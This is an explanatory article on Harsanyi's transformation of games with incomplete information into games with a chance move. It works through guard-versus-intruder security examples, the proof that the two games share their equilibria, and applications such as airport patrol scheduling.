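# Harsanyi's transformation: turning an unknown opponent into a chance move, and its use in security games

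## Facing an opponent whose type is unknown

Harsanyi's transformation is a method in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It applies when participants do not know one another's aims, means or beliefs. The method replaces the unknown facts about each participant with the outcome of a lottery whose odds everyone knows. The economist John Harsanyi (1920–2000) published it in three parts in 1967 and 1968, and it earned him a share of the 1994 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics. Planners who protect airports, computer networks and other targets now use it to prepare for attackers they cannot identify in advance.

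A guard at a small airport can watch either the passenger terminal or the freight depot overnight, but not both. Someone may try to break in, either a saboteur, who would rather damage the terminal, or a thief, who would rather steal the freight. The guard does not know which, and the two call for different precautions.

### When the attacker is known

Harsanyi, in his Nobel lecture *Games with incomplete information*, called game theory a theory of rational behaviour for situations in which each participant must choose with the others' likely countermoves in mind. The participants are the players. In a security game they are the defender, here the guard, and the attacker, here the intruder. Each has a set of actions: she picks a target to guard and he picks a target to attack. A payoff is a number that records how good or bad an outcome is for a player. If the attacker comes to the target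 that she is guarding, the attempt fails and both get 0. If he comes to the other one, the payoffs are these:

| | Terminal attacked, unguarded | Depot attacked, unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | −4 | −1 |
| Saboteur | 3 | 2 |
| Thief | 1 | 4 |

Suppose first that the defender knows she is up against the saboteur, and that he knows her payoffs too. If she always guards the terminal, his best response, meaning the action that gives him the highest payoff given what she does, is to attack the depot. Her best response to that is to guard the depot, but then he does better attacking the terminal, and the cycle repeats, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

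The solution is a mixed strategy, a plan that chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. Players then compare expected payoffs, the averages of possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. An attack succeeds only at the unguarded site, so if the defender guards the terminal with probability *p*, the saboteur gains 3(1 − *p*) on average by attacking the terminal and 2*p* by attacking the depot. These are equal at *p* = 3/5. If he attacks the terminal with probability *q*, she loses 1 − *q* on average by guarding the terminal and 4*q* by guarding the depot. These are equal at *q* = 1/5. At these probabilities, neither can gain by changing plan alone. Her expected loss is 0.8 a night and his expected gain is 1.2.

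Such a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) recounts how John Nash proved in his Princeton thesis that every finite game has at least one. Earlier theory had dealt well with two-person zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Nash's proof also covers conflicts like this one, in which the saboteur gains 3 where the defender loses 4. Wars are seldom zero-sum either. The 1961 article *The Future of Arms Control* treats war and the preparations for it as activities in which enemies can still strike bargains that help both.

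In equilibrium, the saboteur goes to the terminal, the target he prefers, only one night in five, because she is usually there. She needs to know his payoffs to choose how often to guard it, since the probability must leave him with nothing to gain by favouring either target. With the thief's payoffs, the equation becomes 1 − *p* = 4*p*, so she should guard the terminal one night in five instead of three. If she prepares for a thief and a saboteur comes who expects this, he attacks the terminal and her expected loss is 4 × 4/5 = 3.2, four times what it would have been had she known his type.

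### Missing moves, missing rules and missing probabilities

Game theorists distinguish imperfect information from incomplete information. Imperfect information means that every player knows the rules of the game, but some player has not seen an earlier move. If a saboteur picks his target out of the defender's sight, she has imperfect information because she knows what he wants and what he can do, but not which target he chose. Incomplete information means that some player does not know the rules themselves, such as another player's payoffs or available actions. A defender who cannot tell a saboteur from a thief has incomplete information, and she could watch him cut the fence and still not know what he came for.

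*Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) gives the example of an army that does not know how many firearms of a given quality the enemy has. The enemy's stock of guns is as much a part of the game's rules as his preferences are, because it determines what he can do. A player's type consists of everything private to him that matters for the game, namely his payoffs, resources and beliefs.

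By 1967 game theorists had written a great deal about imperfect information but had made very little progress on incomplete information. Harsanyi thought this "a major analytical deficiency", because the parties to real economic, political and military conflicts often have incomplete information. Early game theory had dealt mainly with military questions. Kuhn, the Princeton mathematician who chaired the seminar on Nash's work, recalled there that US military agencies were at first the field's main source of money. The leading applications included missile defence, duels between fighter aircraft and the division of forces among several battlefields, which is the guard's problem on a larger scale.

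A further distinction concerns probabilities. The economist Frank Knight drew it in 1921, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, and R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa carried it into the theory of decisions in *Games and Decisions* (1957). Under risk, the probabilities of the possible outcomes are given. Under uncertainty they are not. A defender with a long log of arrests, half of them saboteurs and half thieves, faces a risk, and she can calculate with it. If each kind of intruder simply went for his favourite target, guarding the depot would cost her 4 × 1/2 = 2 a night on average, and guarding the terminal 1 × 1/2 = 0.5. A defender at an airport that opened last week has no log and faces uncertainty. (Writers on security often use the word differently. In *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* (2018), for instance, "risk" is the potential loss that negotiators try to keep small.)

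Harsanyi assumed that every player assigns probabilities to whatever he does not know, and then picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff. He called this the Bayesian hypothesis. These probabilities are subjective, meaning that they describe the player's own readiness to act on one possibility or another. Objective probabilities are long-run frequencies, such as those an arrest log approximates. Harsanyi found it convenient to think of subjective probabilities as a player's personal estimates of the objective ones. This reading suits burglaries better than a kind of attack that has never happened, where the guard at the new airport has no frequency to estimate. Economists did not adopt the approach at once, and the historian Giocoli, in *Postwar game and decision theory*, describes the rise of Bayesian decision theory and Bayesian game theory as neither easy nor immediate.

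### Beliefs about beliefs

Even if the guard accepts the hypothesis and puts a probability on each kind of attacker, she still cannot work out what the attacker will do. His choice depends on where he expects her to be, which depends on what he believes her payoffs are, and he may know her payoffs no better than she knows his.

Harsanyi numbered the layers, using the simplest case, in which two players each know their own payoffs but not the other's. Player 1's first-order expectation is what he believes about player 2's payoffs. His second-order expectation is what he believes about player 2's first-order expectation, that is, what he thinks player 2 believes about player 1's payoffs. His third-order expectation is what he believes about player 2's second-order expectation, that is, what he thinks player 2 thinks he believes about player 2's payoffs. Player 2's expectations are defined in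 the same way.

In the airport example, each layer of expectations can change what the defender should do. Her first-order expectation, about which type of attacker she faces, matters because she should guard the terminal with probability 3/5 against a known saboteur and 1/5 against a known thief.

For the second layer, suppose she is certain that he is a saboteur, but thinks he has her losses reversed, so that he believes she would lose 1 at the terminal and 4 at the depot. A saboteur who solves the game he believes he is playing will attack the terminal with probability 4/5, rather than the 1/5 of the true game. Her best response is to guard the terminal every night instead of randomising, for an expected loss of only 0.2.

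For the third layer, suppose he is right about her losses, but she thinks that he thinks she takes him for a thief. She then reasons that he expects to find her at the terminal one night in five. Attacking there would gain him 3 × 4/5 = 2.4 on average, against 2 × 1/5 = 0.4 at the depot, so she expects him at the terminal and should again be waiting there. But if he suspects that she has followed his reasoning this far, he will switch to the depot, and that suspicion is another layer of belief.

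*U*₁ and *U*₂ are the two players' payoff functions, which assign each player a payoff for every combination of strategies. Player 1's first-order expectation is a probability distribution over the possible forms of *U*₂. His second-order expectation is a probability distribution over the first-order expectations that player 2 might hold. In general, a player's expectation of order *k* is a distribution over the opponent's possible expectations of order *k* − 1, and the series is infinite.

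The number of expectations also grows with the number of players. In a game with *n* players, each needs *n* − 1 first-order expectations and (*n* − 1)² second-order ones. With three guards and one intruder, that makes three and nine for each player, if each guard counts as a separate player. Probability distributions over spaces of functions also raise technical difficulties. Harsanyi noted that Robert Aumann, a mathematician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, had shown how to overcome these, but still judged that any model built on the series would be "extremely complicated and cumbersome".

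The defender could stop after two or three layers of beliefs about each other's beliefs, but she would then be assuming that the attacker reasons one step less far than she does, and he has as much reason to assume the same about her.

Beliefs also change once play begins. The economist Arrow (2001) called the underlying problem one of "interactive knowledge" in *John C. Harsanyi*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences. If a player's action would depend on their payoffs, an opponent can infer the payoffs from the action. A player who expects this may take the same action whatever their payoffs, in order to hide them. Whether hiding them helps the player depends on the game.

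States deciding whether to arm face the same problem. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) model two countries that simultaneously decide whether to acquire new weapons, each knowing its own propensity to arm but not the other's. Almost always, both countries most prefer that neither arms, but each would rather arm if it expects the other to. A peaceful government has to ask whether its rival is aggressive, whether a peaceful rival might mistake the government for an aggressive one and arm out of caution, and whether the rival has the same worry.

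Harsanyi replaced the entire series of beliefs about beliefs with a single probability distribution over the players' types, which all the players know.

### The arms-control setting

Arrow mentions an early version of Harsanyi's analysis from 1962, the year Harsanyi published an article on bargaining with an opponent whose preferences one does not know. Harsanyi read the original version of the 1967 paper at a game theory conference in Princeton in April 1965, and *Management Science* received the manuscript that June. In the autumn he took part in a workshop in Jerusalem, and he later credited discussions with Aumann, Michael Maschler, Reinhard Selten and others for improvements to the text. The National Science Foundation and the Ford Foundation supported the research.

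From 1966 to 1968 Harsanyi also advised the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to the entry *Harsanyi, John Charles* in the *New Dictionary of Scientific Biography*, he and other prominent game theorists did so through Mathematica, a Princeton consulting group whose principals included Kuhn and Oskar Morgenstern, co-author of the 1944 book that founded the field. The group also included Aumann, Maschler, Selten, Gerard Debreu, Herbert Scarf, John Mayberry and Richard Stearns.

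One of the agency's problems was gradual disarmament. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Aumann, 1995) describes how neither side could tell what a given agreement would be worth to itself, because neither was sure of the other's arsenal or its technology for producing weapons. The guard is in a better position, because she knows what she could lose at each target. Harsanyi also assumed, for simplicity, that his players knew their own payoffs, and warned that the sequences of expectations would otherwise become even more complicated.

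In the consultants' reports to the agency, dating from 1966 to 1968, Aumann, Maschler and Stearns studied players who repeatedly play the same game without being sure which game it is. Sorin, in a review of *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, traces their model to the theory of repeated games, which emerged in the early 1960s, and Harsanyi's new theory of incomplete information. The dictionary entry also credits Harsanyi's research with helping provide the theoretical basis for the Mathematica project. Specialists cited the reports for decades, though copies were scarce. Sorin came across the references in 1978 and obtained three of the reports only through a colleague. MIT Press published the main chapters as a book in 1995.

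## How Harsanyi's transformation works

A plainer version of the guard's problem makes the construction easier to follow. A defender can guard one of two targets, A or B, and an attacker goes to one of them without seeing where she is. If he gets in, she loses 3, whichever target it was. If she stops him, she loses nothing and he gets −1. What he gains from a success depends on his type:

| | Success at A | Success at B | Caught at either target |
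|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, type 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Attacker, type 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Defender | −3 | −3 | 0 |

The attacker knows his type but the defender does not, and both know everything else in the table. Unlike in the airport example, her losses are the same at every target, so any reason she has to prefer one post must come from her beliefs about his type.

This is a game of incomplete information, which Harsanyi labelled G. He set out to construct a second game, G*, in which everyone knows the rules but every player has the same reasons for acting as in G. Game theorists could then apply existing methods to G*. He conceded that this solved only part of the problem, because G* might have a form for which nobody had yet proposed a solution.

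### Reducing ignorance of every kind to ignorance of payoffs

Harsanyi reduced three kinds of uncertainty in a game to one, uncertainty about the players' payoffs. A player may not know what physical outcome a combination of strategies will produce, for instance whether the attacker's drill can open the door at B. He may not know how much someone values an outcome, such as getting the contents of the store behind that door. Or he may not know which strategies someone has, for instance whether the attacker owns a vehicle that can reach B.

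The first two are easy to combine. Let Y(s) be the physical outcome of a strategy combination s, and Xᵢ(y) the value that player i puts on an outcome y. The player's payoff is then Uᵢ(s) = Xᵢ(Y(s)), so ignorance of either Y or Xᵢ leads to ignorance of Uᵢ. The defender can predict the attacker's choice without knowing whether the attacker gains little from B because the door is strong or because he has no use for the goods. Stating payoffs in money does not remove this ignorance, because everyone can assume that a thief prefers more money to less, but few will know how much risk of arrest he would accept to get it.

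Harsanyi handled missing strategies by letting the player keep the action but giving it a payoff so low that he would never use it. Suppose a type 2 attacker has no way of reaching A. The defender can leave "attack A" on his list and set his payoff from it at −2, wherever she is standing. The worst he can get at B is −1, so he will never choose A, just as if he could not. Cheng and Li (2021), in *Matrix Expression of Bayesian Game*, use minus infinity instead, and enter it for every player rather than only for the one who lacks the action. This does no harm as long as nobody takes the action. A defender who solves her game approximately should still prefer −2, because any probability above zero of an infinite loss makes her average payoff minus infinity.

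This device lets everyone work from the same list of strategies, containing every action that any player thinks another might have. The same ignorance can often be described as uncertainty about either outcomes or available strategies. For example, a commander may not know how many guns the enemy has. He is unsure how much damage the enemy's strategy would do if he defines it as firing half of them, but unsure whether the enemy has that strategy at all if he defines it as firing five hundred.

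The transformation also handles doubts about what an opponent knows. An attacker can follow the plan "go wherever the defender is not" only if he has an informant inside the building, so a defender who is unsure about the informant is unsure whether the attacker has that plan. She can list the plan for every type and set its payoff at −2 for types without an informant. The list can include only plans that someone has thought of.

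### Gathering a player's private facts into a type

The payoffs now depend on several facts, and Harsanyi sorted these by who knows them. Facts that everyone knows go into the payoff functions. If nobody knows a fact, each player averages over it using his own probabilities. The defender's loss of 3 at A could be an average of this kind. Neither side may know whether the store there is full, which would make the loss 5, or nearly empty, which would make it 1. If she thinks the two equally likely, her expected loss is 3.

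The remaining facts are private. Harsanyi put those that player i knows about payoffs in a vector aᵢ and the details of player i's beliefs in a vector bᵢ. He called the combined vector cᵢ = (aᵢ, bᵢ) the information vector, because it holds what the player knows, and also the attribute vector, because it describes what the player is like. Each possible value of cᵢ is a type. If two guards know that a camera is broken but the attacker does not, that fact appears in both guards' vectors.

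Player i's payoff is then Vᵢ(s₁, …, sₙ; c₁, …, cₙ), a function of every player's strategy and type. All the players know these functions, but only player i knows the value of cᵢ. In the two-target game, the attacker's vector has two possible values and the defender's has only one, because she has no private information.

### From private odds to a public lottery

Under the Bayesian hypothesis, every player assigns probabilities to the others' types. Harsanyi wrote Rᵢ(c₋ᵢ | cᵢ) for the probability that player i of type cᵢ assigns to the others having types c₋ᵢ. If the defender thinks type 1 is three times as likely as type 2, her probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

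This turns her uncertainty into risk, so she can calculate expected losses. If each type attacked its favourite target, her expected loss would be 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 if she guarded A and 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 if she guarded B. She has no new evidence about the intruder, but has agreed to act as she would if someone had told her the odds.

So far, these probabilities are only her own beliefs. To anticipate her, an attacker has to know that she is using 0.75. If he thinks she is using 0.25, he will overestimate how often she will be at B. He could assign probabilities to her possible beliefs, and she to his, but that would restart the infinite series of beliefs.

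Harsanyi avoided the series by assuming that all the players know a single distribution of types, R*. G* opens with a chance move that draws all the players' types together from R*. Each player sees only his own type, and then they choose their strategies. G* keeps the strategies, types and payoff functions of G and only replaces the separate distributions R₁, …, Rₙ with R*.

In the two-target game, R* gives type 1 a probability of 0.75 and type 2 a probability of 0.25. The tree below gives the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second:

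```
Nature
├── type 1 (0.75)
│   ├── defender guards A
│   │   ├── attacker goes to A    0, −1
│   │   └── attacker goes to B   −3,  1
│   └── defender guards B
│       ├── attacker goes to A   −3,  3
│       └── attacker goes to B    0, −1
└── type 2 (0.25)
    ├── defender guards A
    │   ├── attacker goes to A    0, −1
    │   └── attacker goes to B   −3,  3
    └── defender guards B
        ├── attacker goes to A   −3,  1
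        └── attacker goes to B    0, −1
```

The defender cannot tell the upper half of the tree from the lower half, so she makes one choice for both. The attacker knows which half he is in but not which post she has taken, so he makes one choice as type 1 and another as type 2. Both players know the whole tree. The defender now knows all the rules and lacks only the result of the earlier chance move, so G* is a game of imperfect information.

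For this to work, all the players must accept R* and expect one another to accept it. Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito (2025), in *Game Theory*, argue that "knowledge" is too strong a word here, because nobody can look into another person's mind. They instead require the odds to be "transparent", meaning that the odds are true, everyone believes them, everyone believes that everyone believes them, and so on. They consider this plausible when there is a large population of potential players whose characteristics follow a commonly known statistical distribution. Published burglary figures might give a guard and a burglar such odds, but a defender whose 0.75 comes from a secret intelligence report has much less reason to suppose that the attacker shares it.

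### What Nature does not do

Game theorists usually assign the opening draw to a player called Nature. A set of lecture notes, *Bayesian Games*, describes Harsanyi's trick as introducing nature "as an additional player". Calling Nature a player is a convenience, because it has no payoffs to maximise and its probabilities stay the same whatever the other players do.

Nature differs from an enemy because it picks the attacker's type with fixed probabilities, whatever the defender does. Suppose again that each type attacks its favourite target and that the defender guards A. Nature picks type 2 one night in four, so she loses 0.75 on average. An enemy who controlled the draw would pick type 2 every night, and she would lose 3 each time. If she moved to B, the enemy would switch to type 1. Preparing for such an enemy means planning against the worst type for each post she might guard, which is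 a more cautious problem than the one Harsanyi posed.

Sometimes a real opponent chooses its own type. Cheng and Li separate types that Nature assigns from types that a player chooses on entering the game, and they treat a chosen type as part of the player's strategy. For example, a gang might employ both types of burglar and decide each evening which one to send. If the defender treats that decision as a lottery with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and favours A, the gang can gain by sending type 2 more often.

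The chance move in the transformed game G* need not be a real event. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, distinguishes genuine incomplete information from a situation in which chance has moved and the players have learned different things about the result. The same mathematics can represent both a burglary, an example of the first, and a card game, an example of the second.

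### When the two games count as the same

Harsanyi called G and G* Bayes-equivalent if they satisfy three conditions. The players must have the same strategies and the same possible types in both games. They must have the same payoff functions. And each player's beliefs in G must equal the probabilities that he would get in G* by conditioning R* on his own type:

Rᵢ(c₋ᵢ | cᵢ) = R*(c₋ᵢ | cᵢ) = R*(cᵢ, c₋ᵢ) / R*(cᵢ)

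R*(cᵢ) is the total probability of all the draws in which player i has type cᵢ. Conditioning on that type means discarding every draw that contradicts it and dividing the probabilities of the rest by R*(cᵢ), so that they add to 1.

The two-target game meets the third condition. The defender has only one type, so conditioning on it changes nothing, and the probability of 0.75 in her beliefs only has to match the 0.75 in R*. Every type of attacker is therefore certain of her type. When both players have several types, their beliefs may not fit any single R*. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* proves that if an R* exists, it is essentially unique. If none exists, G may still have equilibria, and *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) finds them using a substitute game.

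Harsanyi then postulated that a player should make the same choices in Bayes-equivalent games. G and G* differ only in that the probabilities are subjective in G and objective in G*, and a player who follows the Bayesian hypothesis uses both kinds the same way. The argument therefore applies only to players who follow that hypothesis. A guard who is warier of guessed probabilities than of measured ones does not, so she has reason to play G and G* differently.

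Harsanyi also defined G from one particular player's standpoint. If the defender believes that everyone's probabilities come from R*, then G and G* are equivalent for her, and she can use G* to choose her strategy. They need not be equivalent for the attacker, who may understand the game differently.

### How one distribution contains the beliefs about beliefs

In Harsanyi's own example, two firms compete on price, and four random events come before play. Two of them settle each firm's costs and finances. The other two settle how much each firm finds out about its rival. The same idea works for the defender. Suppose an informer sometimes tips her off that a type 1 attacker is coming. The tips are unreliable, and the attacker does not know whether she has had one. She now has two types, and R* covers four combinations:

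| | Defender has a tip | Defender has no tip |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker is type 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Attacker is type 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

She assigns type 1 a probability of 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 if she gets a tip and 0.30/0.50 = 0.6 if she doesn't. These probabilities are her first-order expectations.

A type 1 attacker assigns probability 0.45/0.75 = 0.6 to the defender having a tip. He therefore assigns probability 0.6 to her being 90 per cent sure that he is type 1, and 0.4 to her being 60 per cent sure. A type 2 attacker assigns only 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 to her having a tip. The attacker's beliefs about her beliefs are his second-order expectations.

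A defender with a tip assigns probability 0.9 to facing an opponent who thinks it 60 per cent likely that she has a tip, and 0.1 to facing one who thinks it 20 per cent likely. The fourth and all later layers of beliefs can be calculated in the same way from the four numbers in the table, so nobody has to write them down.

Battigalli and colleagues present the same calculation through a story in which the players start out equally ignorant and each then receives a signal, which is his type. They add that the probabilities before the signals are only a mathematical convenience. The beliefs that matter for anyone's choice are those each type holds after receiving its signal.

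### Three accounts of the lottery

Harsanyi described the draw in three ways that give the players the same information and effectively the same payoffs, but each has an awkward feature.

The version set out so far is the random-vector model, in which the players exist from the start and chance then assigns each of them a vector of attributes. Taken literally, this means that the attacker exists, at least briefly, before he knows whether he wants what is at A or what is at B, which is not true of real burglars.

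In the prior-lottery model, chance draws people instead of attributes. The lottery picks one attacker from a population of potential attackers outside the building, 75 in every 100 of whom are of type 1. Harsanyi thought this model best represented the social process that brings a real defender and a real attacker together. It describes the situation as it would look to an outside observer who knew exactly what the players know in common. If the players' types are related, as they are with the informer's tips, the lottery has to draw a defender and an attacker as a pair. The model is not formally a game, however, because the definition of a game requires the players' identities to be settled before any move, including a move by chance.

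Reinhard Selten, another of the arms-control consultants, privately suggested the third version to Harsanyi. It makes every type a separate player. In the two-target game, the players are the defender, a type 1 attacker and a type 2 attacker. Each chooses a strategy, then a lottery decides which attacker is active, and the other gets 0. The drawback is the extra players. With *k*ᵢ types for player i, there are *k*₁ + … + *k*ₙ players, so a defender who lists five types of attacker has a six-player game in which four players are fictitious.

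Expected payoffs are also smaller in Selten's version, because the type 2 attacker is active only a quarter of the time. His success at B is worth 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 to him on average. His choice doesn't change, because all his payoffs shrink in the same proportion. Harsanyi noted that dividing the payoffs by 0.25 beforehand, which turns the 3 into 12, removes this difference.

In Selten's version, every player always knows his own type. The version also works when the players' beliefs fit no single R*, in which case Harsanyi's G* does not exist. Maschler (1997), in *Games of Incomplete Information*, calls the type-players "agents". Treating types as separate players also helps someone who works with G* remember that the type 1 attacker and the type 2 attacker are different people who have no reason to help each other.

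### The table of complete plans

To solve G* by ordinary methods, it helps to turn the tree into a table. Each player needs a complete plan, which gives a strategy for every type he might be. Harsanyi called such plans normalized strategies. The defender has one type and so two plans, guard A or guard B. The attacker, with two types, has four plans. AB, for example, means he goes to A if he is type 1 and to B if he is type 2.

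Each cell contains the payoffs averaged over Nature's draw, the defender's first and the attacker's second:

| | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 0, −1 | −0.75, 0 | −2.25, 0.5 | −3, 1.5 |
| Guard B | −3, 2.5 | −2.25, 2 | −0.75, −0.5 | 0, −1 |

In the cell where the defender guards B and the attacker follows AB, there is a 0.75 probability that he is type 1, goes to A and succeeds, so she loses 3 and he gains 3. There is a 0.25 probability that he is type 2, goes to B and meets her, so she loses nothing and he loses 1. Her average payoff is 0.75 × (−3) = −2.25, and his is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−1) = 2.

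No pair of fixed plans in this table is stable. Wherever she stands, his best plan is to send both types to the other target, and then she would do better by moving. Both sides therefore have reason to randomise, as they did at the airport.

This form of the game, the normal form, grows quickly. An attacker with ten targets and five possible types has 10⁵ = 100,000 plans, each with its own column.

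### Why the equilibria of the two games coincide

*Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* shows that the Nash equilibria of G* are exactly the Bayesian Nash equilibria of G. This needs proof because the table averages over types, while a real attacker knows his type and does not care how he would have fared as the other. In a Nash equilibrium of G*, no player can raise his average payoff by changing his plan. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of G, no type of any player can raise its expected payoff, given its beliefs, by changing what it does. The proof is short when there are finitely many types and each has a positive probability of occurring.

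Fix a plan for every player and call the whole combination s. Let rᵢ(cᵢ) be the probability that R* gives to player i having type cᵢ, and let Zᵢ(s | cᵢ) be the expected payoff of that type, using R* conditioned on cᵢ. Player i's average payoff in G* is then

Wᵢ(s) = the sum, over all types cᵢ of player i, of rᵢ(cᵢ) × Zᵢ(s | cᵢ).

Player i's plan for one type affects only that type's term in the sum. If he changes what he would do as type 1, his payoff as type 2 stays the same.

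Suppose first that every type is doing as well as it can against the other players' plans. If player i switches to any other plan, no term in his sum can rise. Since the weights rᵢ(cᵢ) are all positive, the sum cannot rise either. This holds for every player, so s is a Nash equilibrium of G*.

Now suppose some type cᵢ could gain an amount *d* by acting differently. If player i changes his plan for that type alone, its term rises by rᵢ(cᵢ) × *d* and the other terms stay the same, so his average rises. This means s was not a Nash equilibrium of G*. Therefore, no type can gain in a Nash equilibrium of G*.

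The last step is to return to G, where type cᵢ's beliefs equal the conditional probabilities inside Zᵢ by Bayes-equivalence. The payoffs and strategies are also the same in both games, so a type can gain in G if and only if it can gain in G*. The argument also covers mixed strategies, with expected payoffs in place of fixed ones.

We can use the table to check the step about a single type. Suppose the defender guards A and the attacker follows AB, for an average of 0. As type 1 he meets her at A and gets −1, but he would get 1 at B. If type 1 attacks B instead, the plan becomes BB and he gains 2 as that type. Since type 1 has probability 0.75, his average should rise by 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, which matches the table's entry of 1.5 for BB.

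If G* is finite, Nash's theorem guarantees that it has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. That equilibrium is also a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of G.

If R* gives a type a probability of zero, its term vanishes from the sum, so the average does not change however badly that type plays. Rare types cause a similar problem when a computer stops at an approximate solution. *Bayesian games with nested information* (2024) notes that if no type can gain more than some small amount ε, then no player can gain more than ε on average. The converse is false, because a type with probability r can be giving up as much as ε/r while the average is only ε short of the best. If a program stops within 0.01 of the optimum, a type with a probability of one in a thousand could be giving up as much as 10, which is more than anything at stake in the two-target game. The defender should therefore not rely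 on such a program to predict what her rarest attacker will do.

A game with infinitely many types may have equilibria type by type but none for the game as a whole, even with a common prior. *Games of Incomplete Information, Ergodic Theory, and the Measurability of Bayesian Equilibria* (Simon, 2001) gives an example with uncountably many possible beliefs, which holds if a certain conjecture in ergodic theory is true. The problem does not arise for a defender who considers a finite list of attacker types.

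### What the table of averages leaves out

Harsanyi warned against using the normal form for every purpose. This form, a table of complete plans, represents players who commit before they know their types, which he called immediate commitment. In the situations he wanted to analyse, players choose after they learn their types, which he called delayed commitment. The proof above shows that the timing makes no difference to equilibria in which each player acts alone, but it matters when players can bargain and sign binding agreements.

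Suppose a bargainer is equally likely to be type 1 or type 2, knows which by the time he negotiates, and gets 2 if the talks fail. One agreement would give him 10 as type 1 and 0 as type 2, for an average of 5. Another would give him 4 as either type. The first has the higher average, but type 2 would reject it because he gets more if the talks fail. An analyst who compared only the averages would count type 1's gain as making up for type 2's loss, even though the bargainer is only one type. Governments at a disarmament conference are in a similar position, since each knows more about its own arsenal than the others do.

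Harsanyi's remedy was the semi-normal form. It keeps the complete plans but records a separate expected payoff for each type, so one type's gains cannot offset another's losses. In the two-target game, it replaces the attacker's average payoff with one payoff for each type. When the defender guards B and the attacker follows plan AB, the payoffs are 3 for type 1 and −1 for type 2, instead of the average of 2 in the table.

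The transformation also discards the intruder's actual type. A full description of G can include which of the two types the intruder is on a given night, but a description of G* cannot. In the tree for G*, the type 1 and type 2 branches differ in probability, but neither is marked as the real one. If tonight's intruder is type 2, the type 1 part of any solution describes what an intruder who is not there would have done. The defender still needs that part, because she cannot rule out type 1 and has to choose one post against both types.

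For the same reason, the averages in the table are not predictions of the loss on any single night. If the defender guards A and the attacker follows AB, her expected loss is 0.75, but her actual loss is 0 if he is type 1 and 3 if he is type 2.

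## Describing the attacker as a set of types

The two attacker types in the two-target game were given. A defender who builds her own model first has to list the types herself, because she needs the list to assign probabilities and solve the game. No two intruders are identical, so she has to decide which differences matter.

### When two attackers count as two types

Suppose she guards A with probability *p* and the attacker has watched her long enough to know *p*. A type 1 attacker gets 3(1 − *p*) − *p* on average by going to A and *p* − (1 − *p*) by going to B. These are equal at *p* = 2/3, so he goes to A if *p* is lower and to B if it is higher. Type 2 makes the same switch at *p* = 1/3. When *p* is between 1/3 and 2/3, the two types go to different targets, so her list must include both.

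The table adds three attackers who share type 1's preference for A:

| Attacker | Success at A | Success at B | Caught | Switches from A to B at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | *p* = 2/3 |
| Type 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 | *p* = 1/3 |
| High-stakes | 6 | 2 | −2 | *p* = 2/3 |
| Fearless | 3 | 1 | 0 | *p* = 3/4 |
| Skilled (evades the guard half the time) | 3 | 1 | −1 | *p* = 1 |

The high-stakes attacker wins and loses twice as much as type 1, but he makes the same choice as type 1 at every *p*. If the defender also loses 3 to him, she gains nothing by listing him as a separate type. In general, she can merge two types if they respond alike to every defence she might choose and cause her the same losses.

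The fearless attacker fails this test, because he still goes to A at *p* = 0.7, when type 1 has switched to B. The skilled attacker goes to A unless she always guards it. Even when she is there, he gets through half the time, so she loses 1.5 on average instead of nothing. Types can also differ in their resources. An attacker who cannot reach B goes to A whatever she does.

Two attackers with identical payoffs can be different types because their beliefs differ. Suppose the defender guards A when she has a tip from an informer and B when she does not. A type 1 attacker who thinks the probability of a tip is 0.6 expects to find her at A with that probability, so he goes to A. Another type 1 attacker, who thinks the probability is 0.8, goes to B. An attacker who can see how often she is at each post does not need to guess how likely a tip is, and for that reason Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe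 (2011) leave such beliefs out of their model in *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games*.

Two attackers may also make the same choices but do different damage. Suppose a burglar and an arsonist both have type 1's payoffs, but the defender loses 3 in a burglary and 9 in a fire. If she is sure that the two are equally common, and they also choose alike when both targets are equally good to them, she can merge them into one type with a loss of 6. If she expects to revise her probabilities, she should keep them separate, because the average loss depends on those probabilities.

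### Types in published models

*Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) models a security robot that patrols some of the houses in an area and a robber who picks one house to rob. If the house is off the patrol route, he gets goods worth *v* to him. If it is on the route, the robot catches him with some probability *q*, which is higher for houses early in the patrol. His average payoff from a house on the route is (1 − *q*)*v* − *qc*, where *c* is his loss if caught.

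Robber types differ in how much they value each house and in *c*. If *q* = 1/2 and the goods are worth 4, a house on the route is worth −1 to a robber with *c* = 6 and 1 to a robber with *c* = 2.

To test the speed of their method, Paruchuri and colleagues created up to 14 types by adding random amounts to a base case. They rescaled the payoffs so that, for each type, both the defender's and the robber's ranged from 0 to 1. Rescaling a robber's payoffs does not change his choices, as the example of the high-stakes attacker showed. But rescaling the defender's payoffs separately for each type makes the worst loss from every type equal. This does not matter in a speed test, but a real plan would then treat the worst loss from a pickpocket as equal to the worst loss from a bomber.

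*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that takes this approach and has scheduled police checkpoints and dog patrols at the airport since 2007. Its types represent people such as terrorists, drug smugglers and petty criminals, who differ in their capabilities, finances and planning constraints. A well-financed attacker could do far more damage than an amateur, so the police lose more if he gets through. Capture may not be a pure loss for him, because he may want the publicity. The airport police required at least four types.

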